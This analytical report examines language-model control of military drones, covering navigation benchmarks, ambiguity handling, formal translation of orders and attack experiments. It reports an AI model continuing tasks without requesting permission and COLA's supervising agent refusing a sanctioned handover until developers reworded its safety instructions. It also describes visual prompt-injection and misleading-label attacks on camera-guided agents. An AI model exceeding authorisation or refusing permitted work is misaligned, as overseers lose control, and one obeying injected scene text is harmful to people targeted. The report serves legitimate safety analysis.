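People also misread orders when they can't see what the commander sees. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away the guns. From his hilltop, he could see Russians removing guns they had captured. The cavalry commander, down in the valley, couldn't see them, and when he asked the messenger which guns Raglan meant, the messenger waved his arm. The Light Brigade charged a different battery. A drone above a hangar also has a different view from a commander at a screen, so a phrase that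 fits one object from the commander's position may fit another from the air.

### Reaching the hangar without finding the lorry

Aerial navigation tests most closely resemble order 1. *CityNav* (2024), a benchmark built from 3D scans of Birmingham and Cambridge, has more than 32,000 written descriptions of cars, buildings and other objects. Most descriptions locate the object by named streets or landmarks. To succeed, a simulated drone must find the described object and stop within 20 m of it.

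Crowd workers, who flew the same drone from a web browser with a map in the corner, succeeded in 87.9 per cent of cases in districts reserved for testing, compared with 6.4 per cent for the best model at the time. The human figure somewhat overstates first-time success, because the researchers discarded flights that ended more than 30 m from the target and had people try again. Only 81.6 per cent of first attempts across the whole dataset passed this filter, so first-time success cannot have been higher than about 82 per cent.

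The gap has since narrowed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Is Not Finding*, tested six navigation programs on a corrected version of the descriptions. The best trained program, HETT, succeeded 25.9 per cent of the time. A simple untrained rule that sends the drone to the average position of the landmarks named in the order scored 40.2 per cent. The researchers then added a final step. Once the drone stops, software draws the outlines and names of the landmarks on its camera view, and a small vision-language model trained for the purpose picks out the target. This raised HETT to 54.6 per cent and the simple rule to 61.4 per cent. On the original descriptions, which allow a closer comparison with the crowd workers, the simple rule with the added step scored 49.4 per cent.

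A 20 m radius is generous for a weapon, since several lorries could park inside it. With a 10 m limit, the score for HETT with the added step fell from 54.6 to 38.0 per cent. *RACO* (2026), a study of drones that inspect particular objects, notes that most work in the field doesn't explicitly test whether drones confuse objects of the same category. A drone that stops beside the wrong blue lorry could therefore count as a success.

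Li and colleagues also found that some of these programs make little use of the target's name. They took 386 orders and replaced the target with another kind of object near the same landmarks, for example "parking lot" for "building". The new object was typically 40 m from the old one. HETT's stopping point moved by a median of 4 m. The stopping point of FlightGPT, which uses a much larger vision-language model, moved by 18 m, but not towards the new object. FlightGPT stopped near the new object in 15.8 per cent of cases with the original order and 15.3 per cent with the changed one.

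A drone that behaved like HETT would fly to the north hangar whether the commander said "lorry", "fuel tank" or "radar". An observer might think it had understood the order, particularly if there was only one object beside the hangar. The added step also raised arrivals at the newly named object from 10.1 to 30.6 per cent, but more than two-thirds of attempts still failed. When the target is in view, most of the remaining errors in the main test involve a similar object near the right landmark, as in the example of the two blue lorries.

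The same study tested place names that pointed to the wrong place. Moving all the drawn outlines by 40 m cut success from 51.3 to 34.2 per cent. A model trained without drawn landmarks scored 43.5 per cent, so misplaced outlines were worse than none. Swapping the names between outlines lowered success by 6.1 points. In their main results, Li and colleagues assume accurate positions, which a drone under GPS jamming may not have.

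Marks meant to help a model can also mislead it. Before its special training, the small model tended to treat anything marked on the picture as the answer. A plain yellow box around a similar but wrong object lowered its success from 38.2 to 31.2 per cent, and adding a sentence saying that the yellow outlines were only reference points barely helped. The special training removed this effect. A commander who circles the hangar to show where the lorry is could therefore make a model without that training more likely to choose the hangar.

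### Short orders and detailed ones

Commanders want to use natural language partly so that they can give shorter orders. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models perform on short orders than on orders that spell out the steps, using simulated copies of four real sites. A short order such as "inspect the building on the left" implies a series of steps: find the building, approach it, descend, fly round it at a safe distance and return.

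The best model, π0.5, covered 70 per cent of the intended path with detailed orders and 58 per cent with short ones. Its collision rate was low but doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent. Another model, based on FastVLM, covered 48 per cent of the path with detailed orders and 29 per cent with short ones. In some failures, the drone flew a tidy path around the wrong target. For order 1, this kind of failure would mean attacking the wrong lorry, and an observer could not detect the mistake from how the drone flew.

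These orders were short, but each had one correct answer. The researchers chose a target first, removed ambiguous landmark labels by hand, and had a language model write phrases such as "the building in the upper-left" to identify it. The 12-point drop therefore comes from leaving out the method when the target is settled, whereas Order 3 leaves out the target as well.

Much better results exist. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, report success rates of 78.2 per cent on a benchmark called AerialVLN and 76.9 per cent on another called OpenFly, with a system designed to run on the drone's own computer. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a drone can follow a detailed route. Guo and colleagues calculated how far the drone flies for each word of its instructions:

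| Benchmark | Metres flown per word |
|---|---|
| OpenFly | 1.7 |
| AerialVLN | 8.0 |
| CityNav | 20.9 |
| HUGE-Bench | 32.1 |

The benchmarks also differ in scenery and scoring, so the table can't establish that shorter orders cause the lower scores. Still, a score of 78 per cent on AerialVLN is weak evidence of how well a model would follow an eight-word order to attack something. *AirNav* (Cai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses orders that imitate the phrasing of ten types of user, and the best model succeeded 51.8 per cent of the time in unfamiliar places.

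### When the wording of a military scenario changes

Order 3 asks for a plan, and the older evidence on that kind of task comes from language models that advised on a simulated crisis. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model had to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words.

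The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and scored every pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a difference in substance. All five models exceeded this when given the same prompt repeatedly. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73: the first was to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now, and the second was to spend $200 million on faster delivery of automated defences and permit crews to use non-lethal force.

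Some of that variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. To isolate the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing. The answers still differed in substance, but for three of the four models in this test the differences were only about as large as those from repeating one prompt at a low temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 they were smaller. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. The detailed results fit that claim only when the researchers changed more than the wording, such as the crisis or the adviser's role, and compared the result with low-temperature sampling.

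All five models are now several generations old, so the figures are only a historical record. Later tests have examined how wording affects the software that handles perception and flight, including the detector SAM 3, which is very sensitive to wording. Guo and colleagues included reworded orders in their hardest test set, but they mixed them with unfamiliar landmarks, so their results don't isolate the effect of the rewording.

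Another result from the crisis experiment may be less dated. The models' answers varied less when they responded to a particular incident, a ship that had misfired, than when they responded to the crisis as a whole. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. By the same reasoning, two runs of one model should differ more on order 3 than on order 1, even when the wording of each order stays the same. Variation matters more if some of the plans are unlawful, but the inconsistency score doesn't show whether they are, because it measures only how much two texts differ.

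### Noticing that an order is ambiguous

A machine that asked for clarification whenever an order was ambiguous would avoid many of these errors. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models usually assume an instruction is clear and carry it out. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to detect ambiguity and question the user, and a separate model to move the robot. The researchers tested it on 11 real-world tasks.

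Detecting the ambiguity is the hard part. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) tests whether models can judge if an instruction is ambiguous in a given three-dimensional scene. Its dataset has about 22,000 human-labelled instructions across more than 700 scenes. Leading models couldn't detect ambiguity reliably, although a method designed for the task did better.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) offers an explanation, having tested whether robots that answer questions about their surroundings recognise when a question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information. The robots did not recognise this. Larger models, better prompts and extra training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied more on cues in the text than on what the cameras showed. Order 1 contains no such cue, because only the scene shows how many blue lorries there are.

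An operator with thirty drones can't answer thirty questions a minute, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of 2,000 paired kitchen tasks, matches each ambiguous instruction with a clear version, so testers can count both the necessary questions a model fails to ask and the unnecessary ones it asks. Some of the ambiguous tasks depend on the user's preferences, some on common sense and some on safety, and a good model should ask about some types and carry out others without asking. A military version could keep the wording of the order the same and change only the number of blue lorries in the scene.

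General-purpose agents sometimes exceed what a user has authorised without requesting permission. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model continued tasks without requesting permission in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". The reports describe no weapon, and a drone controller with a short list of functions has fewer ways to exceed its orders. But a developer who rewards a model for finishing missions despite obstacles may end up with one that requests permission less often.

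### KnowNo: a rule for when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a rule that turns a model's uncertain scores into a decision to act or ask. Their method, KnowNo, works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
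2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software discards every option below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out.
5. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose. If the right option isn't among those it offers, the person stops it.

The threshold comes from examples with known answers. The researchers used 400, and for each one they calculated 1 minus the score of the correct option, which is large when the model rated the right answer poorly. To aim for 90 per cent success, the basic version puts these 400 numbers in order and takes the 361st, because 401 × 0.9 rounds up to 361. Call that number $\hat q$. The options that survive are

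$$C=\{\,y : f(y)\ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

where $f(y)$ is the score of option $y$. If $\hat q$ is 0.70, the threshold is 0.30.

Suppose a drone with order 1 finds two blue lorries, and the model, with three options for simplicity, gives these scores:

| Option | Score | At least 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the lorry by the door | 0.55 | Yes |
| Attack the lorry by the fence | 0.35 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | No |

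Two options remain, so the drone asks which one is meant. A program that chose the highest-scoring option would have attacked the lorry by the door. With a threshold of 0.40, the drone would also have attacked that lorry without asking. If the user demands a higher success rate, the threshold is lower and the drone asks more questions.

Unusually, KnowNo's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model's scores. If the scores are poor, calibration lowers the threshold and the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

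### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks, provided that those tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the person answers correctly. With a slightly stricter setting, Ren and colleagues make this guarantee hold with 99 per cent confidence for a single set of 400 examples. Some failures are stops rather than wrong actions, because a person who sees no correct option stops the robot. If people always answer correctly, a drone attacks the wrong thing only when a single option remains and that option is wrong.

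The guarantee is an average over all tasks and does not apply to each kind of task separately. Suppose that 5 in every 100 missions under order 2 involve an armoured ambulance, and the software confidently attacks it every time. The software can still complete 95 per cent of its missions correctly and meet a target of 90 per cent. A commander who cares more about ambulances than about missed tanks would need to calibrate the ambulance cases separately, with enough examples to set a threshold.

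Order 3 is also difficult because somebody has to label the correct answer in each calibration example. This is easy for a bowl and a microwave, but several plans for the bridge may be acceptable, and officers and lawyers may disagree about which. Ren and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several acceptable answers, and to multi-step plans by calibrating on whole sequences, but people still have to supply the labels.

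The condition that the examples and the real cases come from the same distribution is the most likely to fail in a war. An armed force would probably collect its examples on a training range, with its own vehicles and in tolerable weather. At the front, the drone would face smoke, damaged vehicles and an enemy trying to confuse it. If camouflage means that the correct option reaches the 0.30 threshold in only 70 per cent of cases, the promised 90 per cent no longer holds, and nothing in the software shows this. If a decoy scores 0.80 and the real lorry 0.15, only the decoy clears the threshold, so the drone does not request clarification.

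Fresh examples from the front would help. But people would have to work out the right answer in several hundred cases, and the enemy could change its camouflage before they finished.

An operator must also be available to answer the drone's question and must choose the right lorry, which depends on whether operators notice a misreading. If jamming has cut the link and the drone defaults to the target with the highest score, it attacks the lorry by the door, which scored 0.55, and the commander never learns that there were two lorries.

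## Experiments in translating orders into formal mission specifications

If software picks one of two blue lorries without showing anyone its choice, nobody can correct it. Researchers have tried to expose such choices by having the model write its interpretation of the order as a formal specification, in a language with exact rules. Conventional software then checks the specification, plans a mission that satisfies it and passes the plan to an autopilot, so the model doesn't control the vehicle.

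This confines the language model to the first step, but an error there carries through to every later step. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robots that handle objects, warns that a planner with the wrong specification "will faithfully optimize for the wrong task".

### The languages a model can write in

| Output | What the model writes | What software can check before launch |
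|---|---|---|
| Structured commands | A list of functions with settings, such as "survey, zone 4" | Each function exists and allows those settings |
| Behaviour tree | Branches of conditions and actions, such as "if approved, continue; otherwise keep watching" | No branch reaches an action without passing its conditions |
| Planning language | A goal, to be reached with actions that engineers have described | Some sequence of those actions reaches the goal |
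| Temporal logic | Rules about what must always, never or eventually happen | The whole planned mission obeys the rules |
| Battle Management Language or C2SIM | Who does what, where, when and why, in standard terms | Every field holds a permitted term |

Structured commands are the simplest form of specification. Scout AI's orchestrator generates them, and Krishnan and Ting propose translating speech into a command queue that they first designed in 2014 for an interface modelled on strategy games. Such commands specify a drone's next action, but they can't express a standing rule, such as "never enter the clinic zone", unless a programmer has built a function for it.

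Battle Management Language came from efforts to write orders that people, simulated units and robots could all interpret the same way. C2SIM, a later standard, carries orders and reports between command systems, simulations and uncrewed vehicles. An order in this form needs a task from a fixed list. For order 3, the commander could state the goal of ending resupply in the "why" field, but somebody would still have to choose a task such as "block" or "destroy" for the "what" field. If a language model fills in the form, it selects the task, although the commander can at least read which one it selected.

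Temporal logic suits translation experiments because software can check whether two formulas mean the same thing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities. Users needn't write either by hand. The overview *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes tools that accept structured English or graphical input, as well as translation by language models.

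### Order 2 in symbols

Suppose that the commander replaces order 2 with a more careful version: "Survey the area. Never enter the clinic zone. Never engage an object unless it is classed as armoured and a person has approved it." In LTL, this becomes:

$$\varphi=\Box\neg c\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Box\big(e_i\rightarrow(a_i\wedge h_i)\big)\;\wedge\;\Diamond s$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
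| $\Box$ | At every moment from now on |
| $\Diamond$ | At some moment, now or later |
| $\neg$ | Not |
| $\wedge$ | And |
| $\rightarrow$ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| $\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}$ | The same rule for each of the $n$ objects the software is tracking |
| $c$ | The drone is in the clinic zone |
| $e_i$ | The drone engages object $i$ |
| $a_i$ | The detector classes object $i$ as armoured |
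| $h_i$ | A person has approved object $i$ |
| $s$ | The drone has surveyed the whole area |

The first part, $\Box\neg c$, means the drone is never in the clinic zone. The middle part allows the drone to engage an object only if the detector classes that object as armoured and a person has approved the engagement. The last part requires the drone to eventually complete the survey.

This formula does not require an attack, so a drone that surveys the area and flies home satisfies it, however many tanks it has seen. The original order said "attack any armoured vehicle", and the translator has to decide whether "any" gives permission or imposes a duty, which the commander may never have considered. To impose a duty, a programmer could add $\Box((a_i\wedge h_i)\rightarrow\Diamond e_i)$ for each object, which obliges the drone to engage everything that is both classed as armoured and approved.

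The formula also omits the noon deadline. Because "eventually" has no time limit in LTL, a drone could keep postponing the survey, and no observer could identify a moment when it broke the rule. STL can add the limit. If the commander gives the order at 10:00 and the software counts in minutes, $\Diamond_{[0,120]}\,s$ requires the drone to finish by noon. *T3 Planner* (2025), a framework that translates instructions into STL, handles such deadlines as well as regions that a robot must visit or avoid.

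### What a checker can prove

A checker takes the formula and a model of the mission, which describes the states the drone can be in and the moves between them. It then searches for a sequence of moves that breaks the formula. For the careful version of order 2, it can establish three things before launch:

- The planned route stays out of the clinic zone. If one leg cuts across a corner of the zone, the checker can identify that leg.
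- The requirements are compatible. If the survey area includes the clinic's own street, the drone may be unable to complete the survey without entering the zone, and the software can report the conflict.
- No path through the modelled control software leads to an engagement while the approval flag is off.

This is much stronger evidence than a few successful flights, because a proof covers every path in the model. However, it covers only the model, and wind could push a real drone off an approved route and into the clinic zone, so the planner should leave a margin around the zone. Checking can also be slow, because the time known methods need grows exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

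A planner can also reject an impossible order. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested their system, Lang2LTL, on a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces. It correctly translated 52 commands, including 12 that no plan could satisfy, and the robot aborted those 12. A comparison system, in which a language model wrote Python code for the robot, behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and didn't explicitly identify the impossible ones.

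### What the proof takes on trust

Every letter in the formula gets its value from outside the logic. The detector sets $a_i$, so the checker can prove that the drone engages only objects *classed* as armoured, but not that they *are* armoured. In the made-up example in the section on benchmarks, the detector flagged 68 objects, about 50 of them wrongly. All 68 satisfy $a_i$, so human approval is the only part of the rule that can prevent a strike on the wrongly flagged objects.

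Software attaches the approval $h_i$ to a numbered track, so if two vehicles pass under a bridge and the tracker swaps their numbers, the approval transfers to the wrong vehicle. The approved vehicle could also park beside a school, and $h_i$ would stay true unless someone had written a rule that makes approvals expire. The value of $c$ can be wrong too, because a clinic that opened yesterday may not be on the map.

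Some specifications contain whole descriptions instead of letters. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robot's formula requires it to go near and pick up a "blue_ball" that "isbelow(table)", then release it at a potted conifer. Order 1 would look much the same, with a blue lorry beside a hangar. The formula fixes the exact sequence of steps, but whether the robot has reached the right ball depends on perception. Along with the plan, the system saves a record of the object it matched to the description. A similar record for a weapon would show an investigator which lorry the software had chosen.

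### Order 3 has no single correct formula

Let $x$ mean that a supply lorry crosses the bridge, $f$ that the ferry carries supplies across, and $b$ that the bridge is down. If the mission covers only tonight, a translator could write order 3 in at least three ways:

- $\Box\neg x$: no supply lorry ever crosses the bridge.
- $\Diamond b$: the bridge comes down at some point.
- $\Box\neg(x\vee f)$: no supplies cross by lorry or by ferry ($\vee$ means "or").

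An officer could defend any of these. With $\Box\neg x$, the planner still has to choose between blocking the road, attacking lorries and destroying the bridge. Translating the order into logic therefore leaves it as loose as before and moves the choice of target from the language model to the planner. The planner is easier to analyse, but a person still isn't making the choice. Whether $x$ happens also depends on the enemy, so any proof needs assumptions about what a lorry driver does on seeing a drone.

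With $\Diamond b$, the translator has chosen the target, and the enemy can still use the ferry. The last formula covers the ferry, but it allows the planner to sink a ferry full of civilians. Somebody would have to add a limit to prevent that, because the commander's sentence doesn't contain one.

### Well formed, equivalent and intended

Reported accuracy figures can rest on different standards for a correct translation. The weakest standard is that the formula is well formed, meaning it obeys the grammar of the logic. A translator that reverses the arrow in the engagement rule writes $(a_i\wedge h_i)\rightarrow e_i$. This formula is well formed, but it obliges the drone to engage every object classed as armoured and approved, and places no limit on engaging anything else.

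In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct only if software finds it logically equivalent to a reference formula. This stricter standard would catch the reversed arrow.

A formula can be equivalent to a reference and still not mean what the commander meant. "A person has approved it" could mean that someone approved the object as a target, or only that someone agreed with the detector's label. Both readings produce the same formula but give $h_i$ different meanings, so two officers could sign it and expect different behaviour.

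The person who writes the reference can also make mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand LTL and found that translating from English into the logic was the most common source of errors. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made similar errors to learners.

### Translation accuracy, 2023 to 2026

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old, but their designs are still instructive. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a machine to translate into a formula, and collected 36. The best model translated 16 (44 per cent) as the expert had intended. The tool also shows which phrase produced which piece of the formula, so that a user can correct the pieces. After up to three rounds of correction, the total rose to 31 (86 per cent). However,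 the researchers already knew the intended answer when they made these corrections, whereas a commander would first have to notice the error.

At least 9 of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. For example, one expert wrote that whenever *a* holds, *b* "must hold in the next two steps", meaning now or one step later, but the tool translated this as exactly two steps later. If *a* is a recall order and *b* is the drone turning back, the tool's version would let the drone turn back one step later than the expert allowed.

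*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the task by replacing every object and action with a placeholder, so that the model had to translate only the logical structure. Trained on about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, the model scored 97.5 per cent on test sentences written with help from GPT-3 and 90.1 per cent on instructions from volunteers. Tests using machine-written sentences may therefore overstate how well a translator handles people's instructions.

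Lang2LTL also uses placeholders, but it then has to connect them to a map. Given "go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank", it finds the two place descriptions, matches each to a landmark and translates "go to A, but only after visiting B" into a formula. Liu and colleagues report 81.8 per cent accuracy across 21 cities that the system had not seen. On an older set of commands from crowd workers, it scored 49.4 per cent without further training. If two landmarks have the same description, such as two branches of a coffee chain, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Given an order about a blue lorry when there are two, it would produce a correct formula but pick the target at random.

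Matching phrases to objects and actions is also the main weakness in later work. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced test sets for a warehouse, traffic lights and search and rescue. When the sentences already contained the right placeholders, the best translator scored 100 per cent on all three. When the software also had to find the relevant phrases and match them to named objects and actions, the best result was 46 per cent for the warehouse, 60 for traffic lights and 54 for search and rescue.

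Even those lower figures may be too high. They are almost the same as the results of a separate test that accepts a formula if it gives the right result on two sample sequences of events. A wrong formula can sometimes pass that test. In the warehouse, the best matching method got every term right in only 13 per cent of sentences, so some of the formulas that passed probably contained a wrong term.

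Current models do better, but they still make errors. Schön and colleagues tested two of the strongest, once each, alongside a small translator of their own that runs on the robot:

| Benchmark | What makes it hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open APs | Places and objects not known in advance | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Unseen Patterns | Nested rules unlike those in the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
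| Mine Rover | Varied wording, but a fixed set of 36 terms | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator answers set questions about the order, such as whether there is a place the robot must never go and, if so, which one. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers. On the two benchmarks where a set list of questions is enough, the translator takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so it would work on a drone that had lost its link to a data centre. Schön and colleagues designed it to work without asking the user for clarification, which helps when the link is down but is a poor fit for an order like "stop the enemy resupplying".

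None of these tests uses orders from a commander to a weapon. The mine commands, which include blasting a vein and leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds, are the closest, but a language model paraphrased them. Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce.

### Ten orders in a row

A commander gives more than one order. If a translator gets each order right with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, the probability that ten orders all come out right is

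$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

A translator that is right 95 per cent of the time on each order will get at least one of ten orders wrong about four times in ten. To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time on each order. At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, the chance of ten correct translations in a row is about 75 per cent for the mine commands, 39 per cent for the open set of places and objects, and 5 per cent for the nested rules.

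Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. A translator that misreads "unless" will probably misread it every time, so errors will be concentrated in the missions of commanders who use the word often. At the extreme, all ten orders would be right 95 per cent of the time and all ten wrong the other 5 per cent. On average, one order in twenty is wrong whether or not the errors are independent, but repeated errors are easier for testers to find and fix.

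### COLA: structured commands in flight

Most of these experiments end with a formula, but in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan also tested their system, COLA, in live flights with three drones. The US Air Force partly funded the work. COLA uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to turn an operator's words into structured commands. Given "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", it calls one function that sends the yellow drone back and another that gives its waypoints to the blue one. The model can also return an error with a request for clarification.

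An outside team observed the four test flights, in which safety pilots launched the drones and then handed over control. In the first flight, wind caused one drone to miss its final waypoint, so it didn't return on its own and needed a manual override. In the second and third, the supervising agent refused to take control because it judged safety conditions unmet, possibly because of a discrepancy in the reported altitude. The operator repeated the command without success. After the researchers refined the prompt's safety instructions, the fourth flight went as planned, and the drones also carried out an unplanned request to send one of them home and reassign its waypoints.

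Ludwig and colleagues give no figure for the accuracy of the translation in these flights, but the flights show a drawback of leaving a safety check to a language model. The agent refused a handover that its developers wanted, and they got past the refusal partly by rewording its instructions. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that such systems need deterministic safety logic, meaning fixed rules in ordinary code. The middle part of the formula for order 2 is such a rule.

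A formal layer has drawbacks. *VernaCopter* (2024), a planner that has a language model write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), was more consistent than planning directly from plain language, but it sometimes produced overcautious or impossible plans. For a weapon, too much caution is usually better than too little.

### Reading the formula back

The most obvious safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the commander whether it is right. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge such specifications. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for one team's movements, then asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a loss.

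Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three answers. Putting the rules into English made no significant difference. Participants also tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. A commander with the same bias would accept most bad translations along with the good ones.

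The experiment is limited evidence about commanders. Its English version translated the symbols line by line, and a current language model could write a much clearer one. The participants also had to judge whether the rules were good enough to win, which is harder than checking them against one's own intention. But a reader can still miss an error when the English is fluent. If a tool translates its mistaken formula back as "*b* must hold in two steps", the expert who wrote "in the next two steps" may well approve it.

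### Rehearsing the plan in simulation

A commander can judge a simulation of what the drones would do more easily than a rule. A route through the clinic zone would be immediately visible. The commander who gave order 3 might also see that the software's plan includes an attack on the ferry.

A simulation tests only the situations that somebody has put into it. If the simulated town contains no armoured ambulance, the commander won't see the drone request permission to attack one. COLA's developers had simulated similar missions extensively, yet the live flights still produced behaviour they hadn't anticipated. Ludwig and colleagues link these surprises to the model's sensitivity to prompt wording, inconsistent telemetry and field conditions.

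Examples could make up for some of this. English and colleagues pair each formula in their test sets with one sequence of events that satisfies it and one that breaks it. An orchestrator could do the same for an order, choosing examples the commander might object to, such as "These rules would let the drone attack a police carrier if you approve it. Is that right?" The commander would then judge a particular case instead of a rule. None of these experiments tested whether this reduces the tendency to approve.

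### Restricting the vocabulary

The mine rover, whose designers fixed the terms and types of rule in advance, had the strongest results in the 2026 tests. Dstl's standard messages and C2SIM follow the same principle. For rules about places, a commander can avoid translation by drawing the clinic zone on a map.

A small vocabulary limits what the commander can express. As Schön and colleagues point out, a translator can be right only if the intended formula is among those it can produce, so its overall accuracy is

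$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{expressible})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{expressible})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the orders commanders want to give fit the vocabulary, and that the translator gets 97 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy is then about 78 per cent. The handling of orders that don't fit matters more for safety than this average. The small translator turns every possible set of answers into a valid formula, so it can turn a poorly fitting order into a valid specification for a different mission. A safer design would reject such orders.

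Such a design would reject order 3 until the commander named a type of target or a method, which would slow down a commander in a hurry. It would accept the careful version of order 2, but choosing "armoured" from a menu doesn't specify how the detector should handle an ambulance.

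## Attack experiments: misleading text and images in the model's view

Even a proof that a drone obeys its rules depends on the output of the model that interprets its camera images, and people on the ground can put misleading text or images in front of the camera. Attack experiments test how much this can change what a machine does.

### Orders and scenes in one input

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe a vision-language agent as a function:

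$$A=f\big((p,u),v\big)$$

Here $p$ is the developer's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's order, $v$ is the camera image and $A$ is the resulting plan. The model converts the words and the image into the same kind of numbers and processes them together. If the image contains a sign, the model processes the sign's words along with the order, and nothing reliably marks which came from the user. A developer can at least put a web page in a separately labelled block of text, but a photograph has no such blocks.

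Prompt injection means text or images in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. It can be hard to decide what counts as wrong, because a robot should obey some signs. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that directs a car to turn. The same wording could send the car round a roadblock, to a car park the driver doesn't want, or off a cliff.

An enemy could interfere with a drone in at least four ways:

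- **Misleading label:** Text changes what the model takes an object for. The drone still follows order 1, but attacks a different lorry.
- **Visual command:** The model obeys text in the scene as if the user had given it. The drone might abandon the lorry altogether.
- **Altered image:** Someone changes an image in ways that people don't notice but that affect the model.
- **False message:** Someone forges an order or a report on the data link. The model may then read the scene perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

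Only the visual command fits the strict definition of prompt injection well, but researchers often use the term for labels and altered images too.

### The apple and the iPod

Experiments with misleading labels go back to CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues) reported on units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Handwritten text could therefore make CLIP misidentify objects. In the best-known example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note. In a separate test, *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) found that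 CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 per cent confidence.

This happens because a word written in part of an image can move that part's vector towards the vector for a phrase containing that word. Models developed after CLIP also have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

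Their own experiment used a simulated household robot that fetches objects. The attacker could leave printed labels in the house and knew what kinds of object the robot handled, but had no access to its software. The labels misled the robot in 67.8 per cent of 59 runs, and in some of those runs it picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

That rate applies to a modified robot. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP because they expected the robot's standard detector not to respond to text. They also selected the 59 runs from 1,199, because the robot failed so often without any attack that they couldn't measure a label's effect in most runs.

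The more useful finding for drones is that the robot stored the wrong name in its map of the house, so the error lasted after the label was out of view. If a swarm shares a map of targets, one drone's misreading could spread to drones that never saw the label.

### Signs aimed at drones and vehicles

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested written signs on systems that make decisions from camera images. They assumed the attacker knew the system's task and standing instructions and could try signs on the same model beforehand. The attacker couldn't see the model's internal numbers, touch the vehicle or tamper with its camera feed.

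The researchers used software to search for signs that worked across a set of images, then tested those signs on new images. They also printed signs for a small robot vehicle with another vehicle in its way. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without a sign and then with one.

| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
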